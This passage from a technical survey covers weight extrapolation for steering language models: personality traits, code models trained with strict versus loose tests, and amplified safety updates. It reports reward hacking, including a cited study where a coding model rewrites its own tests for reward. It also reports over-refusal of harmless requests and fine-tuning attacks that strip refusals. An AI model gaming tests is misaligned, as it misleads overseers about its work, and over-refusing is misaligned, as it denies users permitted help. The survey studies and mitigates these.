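|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
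| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues say that subtracting a low-trait update raises the trait, as one would expect, but in their figures all five scores end up below the base model's. The shared part c may explain this. Subtracting the high update gives −c − d, and subtracting the low one gives −c + d. Subtracting the low update gives the higher score for every trait, as the sign of d predicts, but removing c lowers both scores. The transcripts fit this explanation, because the models began to add disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. Both runs had taught the model to talk like a person, and subtracting either update undid some of that. Moving along the line through the high and low models would avoid this problem, because c keeps its trained strength.

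A second problem appeared when several traits were added at once. With five updates together, AlpacaEval scores fell once the multipliers added up to more than 2.0. The ten updates had cosine similarities above 0.3, so they overlap considerably, and five updates at 0.4 each add about as much of any component common to all of them as one update at 2.0. That shared component may set the limit, although Sun and colleagues did not test any update on its own at a multiplier above 2.0.

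### Reversing preferences

*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes two newer methods that build directions from opposing behaviours: Fierro and Roger's contrastive weight steering, and Liang and colleagues' Preference Vectors. Preference Vectors trains one model with DPO on a set of preferences and another on the same set with the labels reversed, then subtracts one model's weights from the other's.

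Training with DPO on original and reversed labels produces an unusually well-matched pair of models. Both runs start from the same model, where swapping the labels reverses the sign of the DPO gradient, so their first updates are exact opposites with no shared part. A shared part can develop only later, as the two models diverge.

Good matching does not remove every confound. If preferred responses are usually longer, as they are in UltraFeedback, the contrast includes length, and amplifying the contrast also amplifies the difference in length.

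### Compared with prompts and other kinds of steering

Between the endpoints, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis compared weight mixing with training new models on mixed data, such as 30% formal and 70% informal text. Style scores from mixed weights differed from those of the retrained models by 0.051 on average. The average difference was 0.109 for DExperts, which adds the difference between two specialists' output scores to a base model's scores, and 0.152 for a similar method that replaces the specialists with prompts. On a larger Llama 2 model, mixed weights and DExperts performed about equally well, at 0.053 and 0.058. Mixing needs one pass through the network per token, while each of the other methods needs three for a single style.

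Past the endpoints, a model can't be compared with one trained on the matching data mix, because no dataset can be 150% formal and −50% informal. Researchers can only check whether the trait strengthens and the text remains sound.

For single personality traits, Sun and colleagues found that adding weight updates covered a much wider range of scores than a method that adjusts trait-related neurons. On agreeableness, the neuron method's scores ranged only from 3.0 to 4.2. Both methods used multipliers up to 2.0, but the multipliers have different units, so part of the difference could be because the weight updates were applied more strongly. Comparing the methods at equal coherence would be fairer.

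Ordinary prompting was harder to beat. Sun and colleagues set all five traits at once and measured how closely each trait followed its intended strength. The table gives average correlations for the questionnaire and for word use in short self-descriptions. DaRE randomly drops part of each update and enlarges the rest to reduce interference between updates.

| Method | Questionnaire, Llama | Word use, Llama | Questionnaire, Qwen | Word use, Qwen |
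|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Neuron adjustment | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Added updates | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Added updates with DaRE | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

Prompting clearly beat the weight methods on the questionnaire, though this may overstate its advantage because the prompt describes the personality with adjectives and the questions ask about similar qualities. On word use, prompting roughly matched the best weight method for Llama and beat it for Qwen. The comparison used only multipliers between 0.1 and 0.4, so it shows how well the methods combine traits within the trained range. For a trait that a prompt can describe, a developer would want to see extrapolated weights beat a stronger prompt before paying for two fine-tuning runs.

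## Strict and loose tests in code training

The style and personality models were trained on different data, so each contrast also included any other differences between the two datasets. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng and colleagues (not the group that developed ExPO) built better-matched pairs. Their coding models started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same problems with the same settings, differing only in the tests that determined the reward. One model's programs had to pass every test, while another's did not have to pass the tests with large inputs, on which slow programs fail.

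The paper presents this as a controlled form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. As a remedy, it proposes extrapolating from the weights of the model trained with loose tests through those of the model trained with strict tests.

### Rewards that ignore large inputs

A competitive programming problem sets limits on running time and memory, and a judge runs each submission on hidden tests. In one problem from the study, the input is a row of up to 100,000 boxes of candies, and the program must count the runs of consecutive boxes whose total number of candies is divisible by a given number. A simple program checks every run. With 30 boxes there are 465 runs, but with 100,000 there are about five billion, far too many for the 2-second limit. A faster program keeps a running total and counts how often each remainder has appeared,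 so it reads the boxes only once. Both programs give correct answers, so the judge can distinguish them only with a large test.

The rewards in the study use this fact. For a program y,

R_k(y) = 1 if y passes every test whose input has at most 10ᵏ characters, and 0 otherwise.

Zheng and colleagues used k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, plus R_∞, which counts every test. An input of 100 characters has room for about thirty two-digit numbers, so the simple candy program would earn full reward under R₂. A program that passes all the tests counted at one k also passes all those counted at any smaller k, so raising k can lower a program's reward but never raise it.

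Input length is only a rough guide to how hard a test is. Another problem in the study asks for the largest palindrome with n digits that is divisible by k. When n is 100,000, the input is only two numbers, about eight characters, so even R₂ would count a test that most simple programs fail.

Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help. The CodeContests training set has more tests per problem than the newer CodeContestsPlus, but few of them use large inputs. After training on CodeContests, 28.9% of a model's attempts at hard problems exceeded the time or memory limit, compared with 15.8% after training on CodeContestsPlus. The main experiments used CodeContestsPlus.

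### Two models, three settings and four outcomes

The larger model has 32 billion parameters and comes from the SFT stage of Code World Model, an openly available coding model from Meta. The smaller one is Qwen 2.5 7B, which Zheng and colleagues first fine-tuned on solutions to coding and mathematics problems. They trained the 32B model in three settings:

- In pure reasoning, the model thinks in text and then submits a program.
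- In tool use, it can make up to six calls to tools that run Python code, including one that times the code on large inputs.
- In agentic coding, it works in a sandboxed terminal for up to 72 turns.

The 7B model was trained only in the pure reasoning setting. In each setting, six runs started from the same checkpoint, each with one of the six rewards. None used a KL penalty.

The main benchmark was LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems sorted by difficulty. Each attempt either solves the problem or fails in one of three ways: the program exceeds the time or memory limit (a resource-limit failure), it gives wrong results (a correctness failure), or the attempt is a format error, which includes cases where the model runs out of tokens before it submits a usable program.

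### Slow programs give way to wrong ones

Stricter tests reduced resource-limit failures, but correctness failures rose by about as much. The table gives results for the 32B model in pure reasoning after 6,000 steps, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. The failure rates are for the 123 hard problems, while the solve rate covers the whole benchmark.

| Result | Trained on inputs up to 1,000 characters | Trained on all tests |
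|---|---|---|
| Resource-limit failures, hard problems | 17.3 ± 1.3% | 8.7 ± 0.9% |
| Correctness failures, hard problems | 37.5 ± 0.7% | 49.0 ± 3.3% |
| Solve rate, all problems | 61.7 ± 0.5% | 61.6 ± 0.2% |

Strict tests halved resource-limit failures, a fall of 8.6 points, but raised correctness failures by 11.5 points. The net rise of 2.9 points is less than the standard deviation among the strict runs, so it is weak evidence that strict tests made the model worse overall, but the tests didn't make it better at solving problems. All six models had similar failure rates at the start of training. By step 3,600 they had spread out in order of their thresholds along a curve that Zheng and colleagues call the correctness-efficiency frontier, and the gaps later widened.

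A program that runs out of time may be wrong as well as slow, so the study includes a check that relabels outcomes with 100 times the usual time budget. The extra time lets a program handle inputs ten times as large if its running time grows with the square of the input size, but only six or seven more items if its running time doubles with each added item. The check can confirm that a program is correct but slow, but if a program still doesn't finish, it remains unclear whether it is correct.

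The averages might also reflect two unrelated changes on different problems. To rule this out, Zheng and colleagues followed individual problems from the loosest model to the strictest and found that 43.7% of the resource-limit failures under R₂ became correctness failures under R_∞.

According to the study, demanding faster programs can produce wrong ones because it changes which kinds of solution reinforcement learning reinforces. The arithmetic of the training method shows how. The runs generated 16 solutions per problem and used a variant of GRPO in which a solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation. Suppose that two of the 16 solutions are correct and fast, four are correct but slow, and ten are wrong even on small inputs.

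| Solution | Advantage with loose tests | Advantage with strict tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | +0.625 | +0.875 |
| Correct but slow | +0.625 | −0.125 |
| Wrong | −0.375 | −0.125 |

The strict reward penalizes a correct but slow program as much as a wrong one. If the group contained no fast, correct solution, every reward would be zero and the training code would skip the problem. A model that could write only slow solutions to hard problems would then learn nothing from getting them right. It may still learn from easier problems to try clever algorithms, including ones it can't yet implement correctly.

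Two transcripts from the tool-use setting fit this account. In a problem about bars falling down a grid, the loosely and strictly tested models both began with an efficient single pass that gave the wrong answer. The strict model spent all six tool calls on variants of that approach, and it failed in all five attempts. The loose model switched to simulating the fall one row at a time, and it passed in all five. On the palindrome problem, both models started with a slow search, which timed out at 100,000 digits. The loose model submitted it anyway, with half its tool calls unused. The strict model used the fact that there are at most nine possible remainders, building the number digit by digit while tracking them. This solution finished the largest case in about half a second, but the strict model succeeded in only one of five attempts at the problem.

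### Past the strict model

The line for extrapolation passes through the model trained on inputs of up to 100 characters (λ = 0) and the one trained on all tests (λ = 1). Interpolated models reproduced the trade-off between resource-limit failures and correctness failures, much as mixtures in *Rewarded soups* traced a curve between two rewards. Extrapolation continued the trade-off in both directions. Above λ = 1, resource-limit failures became rarer and correctness failures more common than in any trained model, and below λ = 0 the opposite happened. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in all three settings and at both model sizes.

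The solve rate stayed nearly flat from about λ = −0.5 to 1.5. Further out, format errors increased because the models ran out of tokens before submitting a program. Over-extrapolated chat models similarly produce endless text, but here the grader records the failure automatically. On hard problems, the 7B model had a narrower stable range, and format errors became dominant especially early on the loose side. It did better on medium problems, which Zheng and colleagues consider a closer match to its abilities.

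The ideal-policy formula from the worked example helps explain the direction of these changes. It applies only by analogy, because the coding runs had no KL penalty. A position λ on the line corresponds to training on (1−λ)R₂ + λR_∞, which gives these rewards:

| Program | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a small test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes small tests, fails a large one | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
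| Passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 2, a correct but slow program scores lower than a wrong one, so a model that followed these rewards would avoid slow programs even when the alternative was a wrong answer. At λ = −1, the slow program scores higher than one that passes every test, so the model would favour slow programs over better ones.

The formula also predicts that the solve rate should rise with λ. When probability leaves slow programs, the ideal policy divides it among the other outcomes in proportion to their existing shares, so some should go to fully correct programs. But the measured solve rate barely moved, either between the trained models or just beyond them. Replacing a slow program with a wrong one was evidently easier for the models than replacing it with a fast correct one.

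In the two-reward example, a specialist trained without a penalty had already reached the peak of its own reward, so extrapolation could not raise it further. Extrapolation also failed to raise the strict model's own reward, which is its rate of passing every test. But if the code models fully matched the example, the loose model would pass all the tests clearly less often than the strict model, and it passed them about as often. Moving along the line between the two models barely changes the solve rate and mainly changes how they fail.

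Extrapolation made successful programs somewhat faster. At λ = 2, programs ran 1.14 times faster (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27) on 141 problems that all the compared models had solved. Using only shared problems ensures that no model looks faster because it solved easier ones. This is the study's best evidence of a real gain in efficiency, since training checked only whether a program met the time limit, not how far below it the program finished. The improvement is modest, at about 12% less running time, whereas replacing the simple algorithm with the better one on the candy problem would cut the number of steps by a factor of tens of thousands. However, the comparison can't capture the largest improvements because it leaves out every program that was too slow to pass.

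### Solving different problems

The solve rate can stay almost constant while the set of solved problems changes. Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of problems that both solved by the number that at least one solved. Overlap fell steadily with the distance between the models on the line, but stayed above 0.54 even between λ = −2 and λ = 3. At an overlap of 0.54, two models that each solved 60 problems would have about 42 in common, and each would solve about 18 that the other did not.

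Some of this turnover is chance. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, it has about a 64% probability of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Nearly half the time, only one of two 50-attempt runs of the same model would solve it. The steady fall in overlap with distance and the opposite changes in strategy in the bar and palindrome transcripts suggest that λ also has a systematic effect.

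Because different models solve different problems, a developer could divide the attempts among several of them. The best single checkpoint solved 66 of the 123 hard problems at least once. Adding interpolated checkpoints one at a time, always choosing the one that solved the most remaining problems, raised the total to 79. Also allowing extrapolated checkpoints raised it to 88. These totals exaggerate the benefit because each added checkpoint also adds more attempts.

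A fairer comparison fixes the total number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model or pool solves at least once in k attempts. Pools with extrapolated checkpoints gained 3.3% at pass@250, the setting that Zheng and colleagues emphasize. A real contest would not allow 250 submissions, so they also filtered the programs with the public tests and submitted only some of those that passed. With one submission per problem, the five-checkpoint pool that included extrapolated models was still about two percentage points ahead.

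The main weakness of these gains is that the pools were chosen on the same problems used to score them. Eleven checkpoints, for instance, allow 462 pools of five, and the best of 462 noisy scores will usually overstate how good that pool is. The benefit was weaker on newer problems from a later release of LiveCodeBench. This kind of selection would produce that drop, but the newer problems could also be harder or favour different strategies.

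The comparison gives each pool the same number of programs rather than the same number of tokens. Models far out on the line often use their whole token budget, so a pool that includes them may need more computing for the same number of attempts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that matching tokens or running time would be a stricter test.

### The layers that control the trade-off

The difference between the strict and loose models spans all the layers and has high rank, meaning that the product of a single column and a single row can't approximate it well. In AlphaRL, by contrast, a rank-1 version of a model's entire RLVR update preserved almost all of the model's accuracy. But AlphaRL simplifies the full change from the starting model, whereas the code study subtracts one trained model from another. If both runs had the same dominant component, subtraction would remove it and leave the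 more complicated remainder.

Zheng and colleagues replaced some layers of one model with the corresponding layers of the other to find which layers mattered. Swapping layers 16 to 47, half of the network, reproduced nearly all of the change in behaviour, and swapping only layers 24 to 31 reproduced part of it. A large weight difference in a layer therefore doesn't mean that the layer controls the trade-off.

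This suggests that extrapolating only the middle layers might work better. If the weight differences in the other layers contribute little to the trade-off but disturb the model's reasoning, leaving those layers at their trained values might delay the rise in format errors. The swaps don't test this, because they insert layers from a trained model without extrapolating them. Zheng and colleagues propose restricting training itself, with low-rank adapters or frozen layers, to see whether the direction can be confined to a smaller part of the network.

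### One good attempt or many varied ones

A second experiment tests whether extrapolation is also useful between models that differ in another way. Ordinary GRPO improves a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, but it can also make its attempts more alike. Zheng and colleagues trained one 7B model with ordinary GRPO and another to maximize the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. They then mixed the two models and generated 200 solutions to each of 454 problems.

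Interpolation moved the models smoothly between reliable single attempts and more varied ones. Extrapolation worked close to the endpoints, but at λ = −0.5 and λ = 1.5 the models scored worse on both pass@1 and pass@100. The stable range was narrower than in the main experiment.

With 1,000 attempts per problem, a pool of five mixed checkpoints again beat either trained model, by 3.5% on all problems and 5.4% on hard ones. Extrapolation contributed little. When an extrapolated model at λ = −0.2 replaced one of the interpolated checkpoints, the pool solved seven new hard problems but no longer solved six other hard problems and six medium ones. The net gain was one hard problem out of 203, with no gain on the benchmark as a whole.

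This experiment is weaker evidence than the first because its two endpoints differed in both objective and stage of training. It is still a reason to read the pooled results cautiously, since most of the benefit can come from combining several different models, without using weights beyond the trained range.

### Does extrapolation suppress reward hacking?

Extrapolating past the strict model works in the narrow sense that it makes the unwanted behaviour, submitting programs that are too slow, less common than strict training alone can.

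But the model doesn't solve more problems, and it writes more programs that give wrong answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the programs will be used. In a contest, slow programs and wrong programs both score zero. In ordinary software, a correct but slow program can be useful on small inputs, and an engineer may be able to speed it up later, while a wrong program can cause damage before anyone notices. Extrapolating toward the loose model might therefore be better for ordinary software, although R₂ itself shouldn't be the goal, because small tests can also miss errors that appear only in larger cases.

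LiveCodeBench's own tests may accept code that is too slow. The falling-bar problem allows up to 200,000 bars, each of which could fall almost 200,000 rows, so a simulation that moves them one row at a time could need about 40 billion moves. The loose model submitted such a simulation and passed, which suggests that the tests for that problem probably contain no case this demanding. Some of the loose model's apparent successes may therefore come from the weakness that the study set out to measure. With better tests, the strict and extrapolated models might have a somewhat higher solve rate than the loose one.

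The remedy also requires the developer to know about the loophole and have tests that close it. Training directly on those tests already removes about half of the resource-limit failures. Extrapolation removes some of the rest, but it requires training a loose model as well. For the 32B model in pure reasoning, each run took 256 GPUs about 44 hours, or more than 11,000 GPU-hours. The method would be more valuable if a direction found using strict tests for a small set of problems also worked on many others, but both models in the study were trained on the full set.

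A correct but slow program is also a mild kind of reward hacking, since it does most of what the problem asks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies a more blatant kind, in which a coding model learns during reinforcement learning to rewrite its own tests and collect the reward without solving the problem. The model first tries to rewrite the tests and fails, then returns to honest solutions, and finally succeeds at rewriting them. This may be a harder case for weight extrapolation, because the direction between a hacking model and an honest one could depend heavily on when the developer saves each checkpoint. By contrast, the loose and strict coding models separated early in training and stayed apart.

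*From Rebound to Remedy* reduces the advantage of solutions whose internal signals indicate a shortcut, before the policy learns from them. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find that the direction of weight updates changes much more in runs that develop hacking than in clean runs. They confine gradients to directions taken from a clean run, which delays the shortcut and better preserves performance on mathematics problems. If hacking generally makes weight updates change direction, a straight line through two checkpoints may represent the training path poorly.

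Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, report that activation steering greatly reduced hacking without a comparable loss of coherence or capability. Directions they extracted from coding tasks also reduced hacking in other domains. The code-extrapolation study covers only competitive programming, so it provides no evidence of such transfer. To address slow programs, a developer can also reward speed directly, as Feng, Xu and colleagues do in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*. A measured running time contains more information than a pass or a fail and can distinguish a slow correct program from a wrong one.

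### Attempts to raise the solve rate

Zheng and colleagues also tried to improve on the trade-off during training. They first gave a program one sixth of the reward for each of the six thresholds it passed, so a program that handled inputs up to 10,000 characters but failed on longer ones would receive 3/6. Unlike the strict reward, this ranks a correct but slow program above a wrong one. The resulting models were still on the same frontier, and a smoother version of the reward did slightly worse.

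They explain this with the ideal-policy formula. Partial credit is the average of the six R_k rewards, so its ideal policy is the geometric mean of the six individual ideal policies, rescaled to sum to one. Partial credit therefore recombines the information in the existing rewards and adds none about why a program failed. They offer the calculation as intuition because it assumes a KL penalty, which their training lacked.

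Their second attempt supplied that missing information. After a failure, the model received a new prompt with the problem, its failed program and a summary of the program's test results, and it learned from trying to repair the program. In a comparison run, the model got the same number of extra attempts but did not see the failed program or the summary. For the 32B model in pure reasoning, the solve rate on the full benchmark was 62.6% with repair training, 61.2% in the comparison run and 61.5% with standard training. On hard problems, it was 30.9% with repair training and 30.8% in the comparison run. The model became clearly better at repairing failed programs, but in the other settings the benefit for writing new ones was smaller and less consistent.

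## Amplifying the safety update in chat models

A chat model that refuses a reasonable request does none of its job, unlike a correct but slow program, which still does part of it. Amplifying a safety update can raise the harmlessness score just by making the model refuse more, since refusals rarely contain anything dangerous. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore the most direct sign of one-term over-optimization in this setting.

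The ideal-policy formula shows how over-refusal can arise. Suppose a harmless question has two possible responses, which the reference policy makes equally likely. An answer scores one point more for helpfulness, and a refusal scores half a point more for harmlessness, because any answer carries some risk of offence. With β = 1 and a weight of 1 on each reward, the ideal policy answers 62% of the time. If the developer triples the weight on harmlessness, the ideal policy refuses 62% of the time.

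*XSTest* (2023), the best-known test for this problem, uses safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as prompts that use a violent word figuratively. One version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of these safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the test to 340 safe prompts, with 240 unsafe ones for comparison, and adds multi-turn conversations. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that most models refuse more harmless requests as they become safer against harmful ones, so a study that amplifies safety has good reason to run such a test.

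### LoX: a reserve against later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Developers who release a model's weights can't control this later training. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes low-rank extrapolation (LoX), which strengthens the safety update before release so that later training has more to undo.

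ExPO amplifies the whole update, while LoX amplifies only its largest components. Let ΔW be the change that preference training made to one weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of rank-1 pieces sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, ordered by their size sᵢ. LoX adds the k largest pieces again with a factor α:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α(s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + sₖuₖvₖᵀ).

If an update had two pieces of sizes 3 and 1, LoX with k = 1 and α = 1.25 would change the sizes to 6.75 and 1. ExPO with the same α would change them to 6.75 and 2.25. LoX thus raises λ to 2.25 along the large pieces and leaves it at 1 along the rest, which Perin and colleagues suspect are mostly noise.

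To choose k, they rebuild the model from the base weights and only the r largest pieces of each matrix's update, and take the smallest r that keeps the attack success rate less than 0.01 above the complete aligned model's. The attack success rate is the share of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench that draw a response with the worst possible safety score from GPT-4o mini. The rebuilt model therefore can't allow any more successful attacks than the complete one. Out of thousands of pieces per matrix, six were enough for the main model and three for each of the others. These pieces are sufficient for refusing harmful requests, but they may also affect other behaviour.

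The main model was LLaMA-2-7B after DPO on 65,600 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Its attack success rate was zero before further training. Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned it on five datasets, with and without LoX at α = 1.25. Dolly and Alpaca are general instruction sets, used here with safety examples removed. Identity Shifting uses ten examples to turn the model into an absolutely obedient agent, and Pure Bad has 100 harmful examples. SafeInst, an alternative defence, mixes safety examples into the later training data. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning.

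| Later training data | Without LoX | With LoX | With SafeInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Identity Shifting | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| Pure Bad | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX lowered the rate in every case. SafeInst did at least as well on four of the five datasets, but it only works if whoever does the later training cooperates, which an attacker would not do.

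Models with LoX could still learn new tasks. After training on GSM8K, accuracy on it was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without. After training on Dolly, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.23 with LoX and 2.07 without. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish a refusal from gibberish, but these results make it unlikely that broken text explains the improvement on those two datasets. The two deliberate attacks have no such check.

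Results on other models were more mixed. For a LLaMA-2-7B model aligned on only 22,500 comparisons, LoX cut the attack success rate from 47% to 13% after GSM8K training but raised it from 69.3% to 81.3% after Identity Shifting. On two Mistral-7B models, it lowered the rate by only three points after Alpaca training. The Identity Shifting figures are averages of three runs that varied widely. With LoX, the main model's runs were 12%, 38% and 77%.

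Longer fine-tuning on Dolly weakened LoX's protection but did not remove it. When Perin and colleagues trained for up to six epochs and kept the most helpful checkpoint, the attack success rate was 33% with LoX and 60% without, and helpfulness was slightly lower with LoX. At the highest learning rate they tried on GSM8K, the attack success rate was the same with and without LoX after one and six epochs, and higher with LoX after two.

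### Does later training use up the reserve?

LoX strengthens a safety component before later training so that more of it remains afterward. For example, if the component has a strength of 1 and later training removes 0.6, only 0.4 remains, but if LoX first raises the strength to 2.25, 1.65 remains. To test whether fine-tuning erodes safety in this way, Perin and colleagues measured the share of the model's total weight change in the top directions of the safety update. For the main model, the share in the top ten directions fell from 0.387 to 0.218 after GSM8K training. Models whose share fell less also lost less of their safety.

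However, the safety component's share of the total change can fall without any erosion, because fine-tuning also adds changes in other directions. If those changes made the total 1.8 times as large, the share would drop by this much even if the safety component stayed intact. The measurement is consistent with a reserve that later training uses up, but it could also reflect dilution by the other changes.

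The experiments with different values of k and α also fit the reserve explanation only loosely, because a simple reserve should give steadily more protection as α grows. After Identity Shifting, the attack success rate with k = 6 was 97.6% at α = 0.5, worse than the 84.3% without extrapolation, and fell below 50% only once α reached 1. With k = 100 and α = 1, it was 7.3%. When LoX amplified the complete update, as ExPO does, the rate rose from 51% at α = 0.5 to about 85% at α = 1.

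Perin and colleagues also mapped the attack success rate over a plane of weights around the aligned model. The model sat in a narrow safe region, and LoX moved it to a wider, flatter one, where the same fine-tuning step no longer made it unsafe. This plausibly explains the protection, but the map measures only attack success. A model in the flat region could be safe because it has become less able to answer any prompt.

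### Curt refusals and broken text

LoX made the main model less helpful before any later training. The table gives scores from 1 to 5 for the original model and for extrapolated versions at α = 1.25.

| Score | Aligned model | LoX, six pieces | Complete update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.08 | 1.79 | 1.53 |
| Clarity | 2.16 | 2.09 | 1.80 |
| Factuality | 2.50 | 2.33 | 1.93 |
| Depth | 1.77 | 1.51 | 1.35 |

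Amplifying only the largest pieces of the update reduced helpfulness about half as much as amplifying the whole update. But for the model aligned on less data, both methods reduced it from 1.36 to 1.18.

In the published examples, LoX models answered harmful requests with "No", "None" or "No such thing" at α = 1.25. At α = 1.5, they produced meaningless sentences about tasks and instructions instead of refusals. Amplifying the complete update produced such text already at α = 1.25. Perin and colleagues had to use α = 0.5 for one Mistral model because larger values produced nonsense.

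The safety judge in these experiments was independent of the preference data that trained the model, although it had helped to choose k. The model became less helpful on release, which is a reason to suspect that it was over-optimized for safety at the expense of helpfulness. The experiments don't rule this out, because Perin and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that look dangerous, and an average helpfulness score doesn't distinguish shorter answers from outright refusals.

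*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) runs a simple version of the missing test on a related method. The method takes the average difference between a model's internal signals on 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions and uses it as a safety direction. It then permanently edits the weights to push the signals in that direction, instead of extrapolating a training update. The test measured refusals of harmful requests and compliance with 512 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

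For the openly available Yi-6B-Chat, refusals of harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with ordinary ones fell only from 99.6% to 97.7%. Compliance fell most for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%. Few of the ordinary requests look dangerous, so this test could understate over-refusal. Still, amplifying safety evidently doesn't have to make a model refuse everything, and the check needed only a few hundred prompts.

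### PEO: amplifying harmlessness raises the helpfulness score

*PEO*, which gives each specialist's update its own extrapolation weight, uses one specialist for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Both train with DPO on BeaverTails, a dataset that labels responses separately for the two qualities. With mixing shares λ_harm and λ_help, which add up to one, and extrapolation weights φ_harm and φ_help, the final model is

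θ = θ_ref + (λ_harm + φ_harm)Δ_harm + (λ_help + φ_help)Δ_help.

The result depends only on the two sums in brackets, so freely choosing two coefficients can produce any model that the mixing stage can.

The search covered seven mixtures and six values of each φ, and compared models on 1,000 held-out BeaverTails instructions. For all four base models, the first mixture in the best setting consisted entirely of the harmlessness specialist. PEO extrapolated only the harmlessness update, with a final coefficient of 1.75 for the two Llama models and Mistral-7B and 2.0 for Gemma-2B. The coefficient on the helpfulness update was 1.0 for Mistral-7B and 0.5 for the other three.

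Two models released with BeaverTails score the answers, one for helpfulness (higher is better) and the other for harm (lower is better). The table shows the scores as helpfulness/harm, averaged over five sets of new instructions. The joint DPO baseline was trained on pairs where the preferred response was both more helpful and less harmful.

| Base model | SFT | Merged specialists | Joint DPO | PEO |
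|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama1-7B | 1.0 / −10.4 | 4.1 / −11.4 | 4.9 / −11.5 | 13.7 / −12.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.5 / −10.3 | 3.8 / −11.2 | 4.2 / −11.3 | 12.6 / −12.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 8.3 / −9.8 | 7.9 / −9.7 | 7.8 / −9.5 | 11.9 / −12.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.9 / −9.5 | 7.6 / −10.8 | 7.0 / −10.9 | 9.6 / −11.8 |

PEO beat plain merging on helpfulness in all 20 combinations of model and instruction set, and on harmlessness in all but two. In those two, the Llama models on the Vicuna instructions, merging was slightly less harmful. PEO's coefficients sum to between 2.25 and 2.75, compared with 1 for merging, so PEO also moves much further from the SFT model.

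There is no direct comparison between PEO and training on a fixed weighted sum of the two rewards. The closest baseline is Safe-RLHF, a reinforcement-learning method that maximizes helpfulness minus a multiple of harm and adjusts the multiple during training. Three versions, all based on Llama1-7B, averaged between 1.0 and 2.2 for helpfulness and between −11.9 and −12.6 for harm. PEO was much more helpful and slightly less harmful overall by these scores, but all three Safe-RLHF versions were less harmful than PEO on a set of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

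Helpfulness rose surprisingly sharply given that PEO was mainly amplifying harmlessness. This may be partly because the two updates have something in common. On Llama1-7B, the harmlessness specialist alone raised the helpfulness score from 1.0 to 4.1. If each update's effect is proportional to its coefficient, PEO's coefficients should give a score of about 8.6, but the measured score was 13.7.

On Gemma-2B, both specialists scored slightly below the SFT model for helpfulness, so the same calculation predicts a fall from 8.3 to about 7.2. The measured score was 11.9, far above the linear prediction, whereas ExPO's gains were smaller than predicted. The updates may work better together than separately, as *PEO* suggests when it describes extrapolation as an escape from a local optimum. Alternatively, the model may have moved into a region where the reward model gives high scores for qualities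 other than helpfulness. Length is an obvious candidate because PEO's answer in one published example is by far the longest of five, but the evaluation doesn't control for it.

In that example, amplification also produced what looks like a real safety gain. Asked for the best way to hide a dead body, the Llama3-8B SFT model, both specialists and the merged model gave advice on hiding it, while the PEO model refused and told the user to contact the authorities. A few selected examples aren't enough to establish how often this happens.

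The scores are weak evidence of a real gain because the judges were not independent. The reward and cost models come from the same dataset that trained the specialists, and they also guided the choice of coefficients. Testing on new instructions rules out overfitting to particular prompts but not to the judges' preferences. Neither term usually fell by those judges' scores, but *PEO* does not test refusals on harmless requests, so it has not ruled out over-optimization of one term. Experiments with preference vectors found models that refused many ordinary requests despite high helpfulness scores, so a high score does not rule out this problem.

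### Preference vectors: high scores and many refusals

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) build one preference vector φ for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. For each vector, they train one DPO model on the original labels and another on reversed labels, then subtract the second model's weights from the first's. A user then adds η_helpful φ_helpful + η_harmless φ_harmless to the SFT model's weights.

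Setting η = 1 already extrapolates. If the two trained models lie at equal distances on either side of a midpoint, φ covers the whole distance between them, so adding it once gives twice the contrast of either model, and η = 1.5 gives three times the contrast. Subtracting the reversed models also improved the results. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, adding only the updates from the original labels gave a helpfulness score of 1.45 and a harmlessness score of 1.27. Using the full vectors raised these to 2.00 and 3.25, and both scores also rose for the study's two other models.

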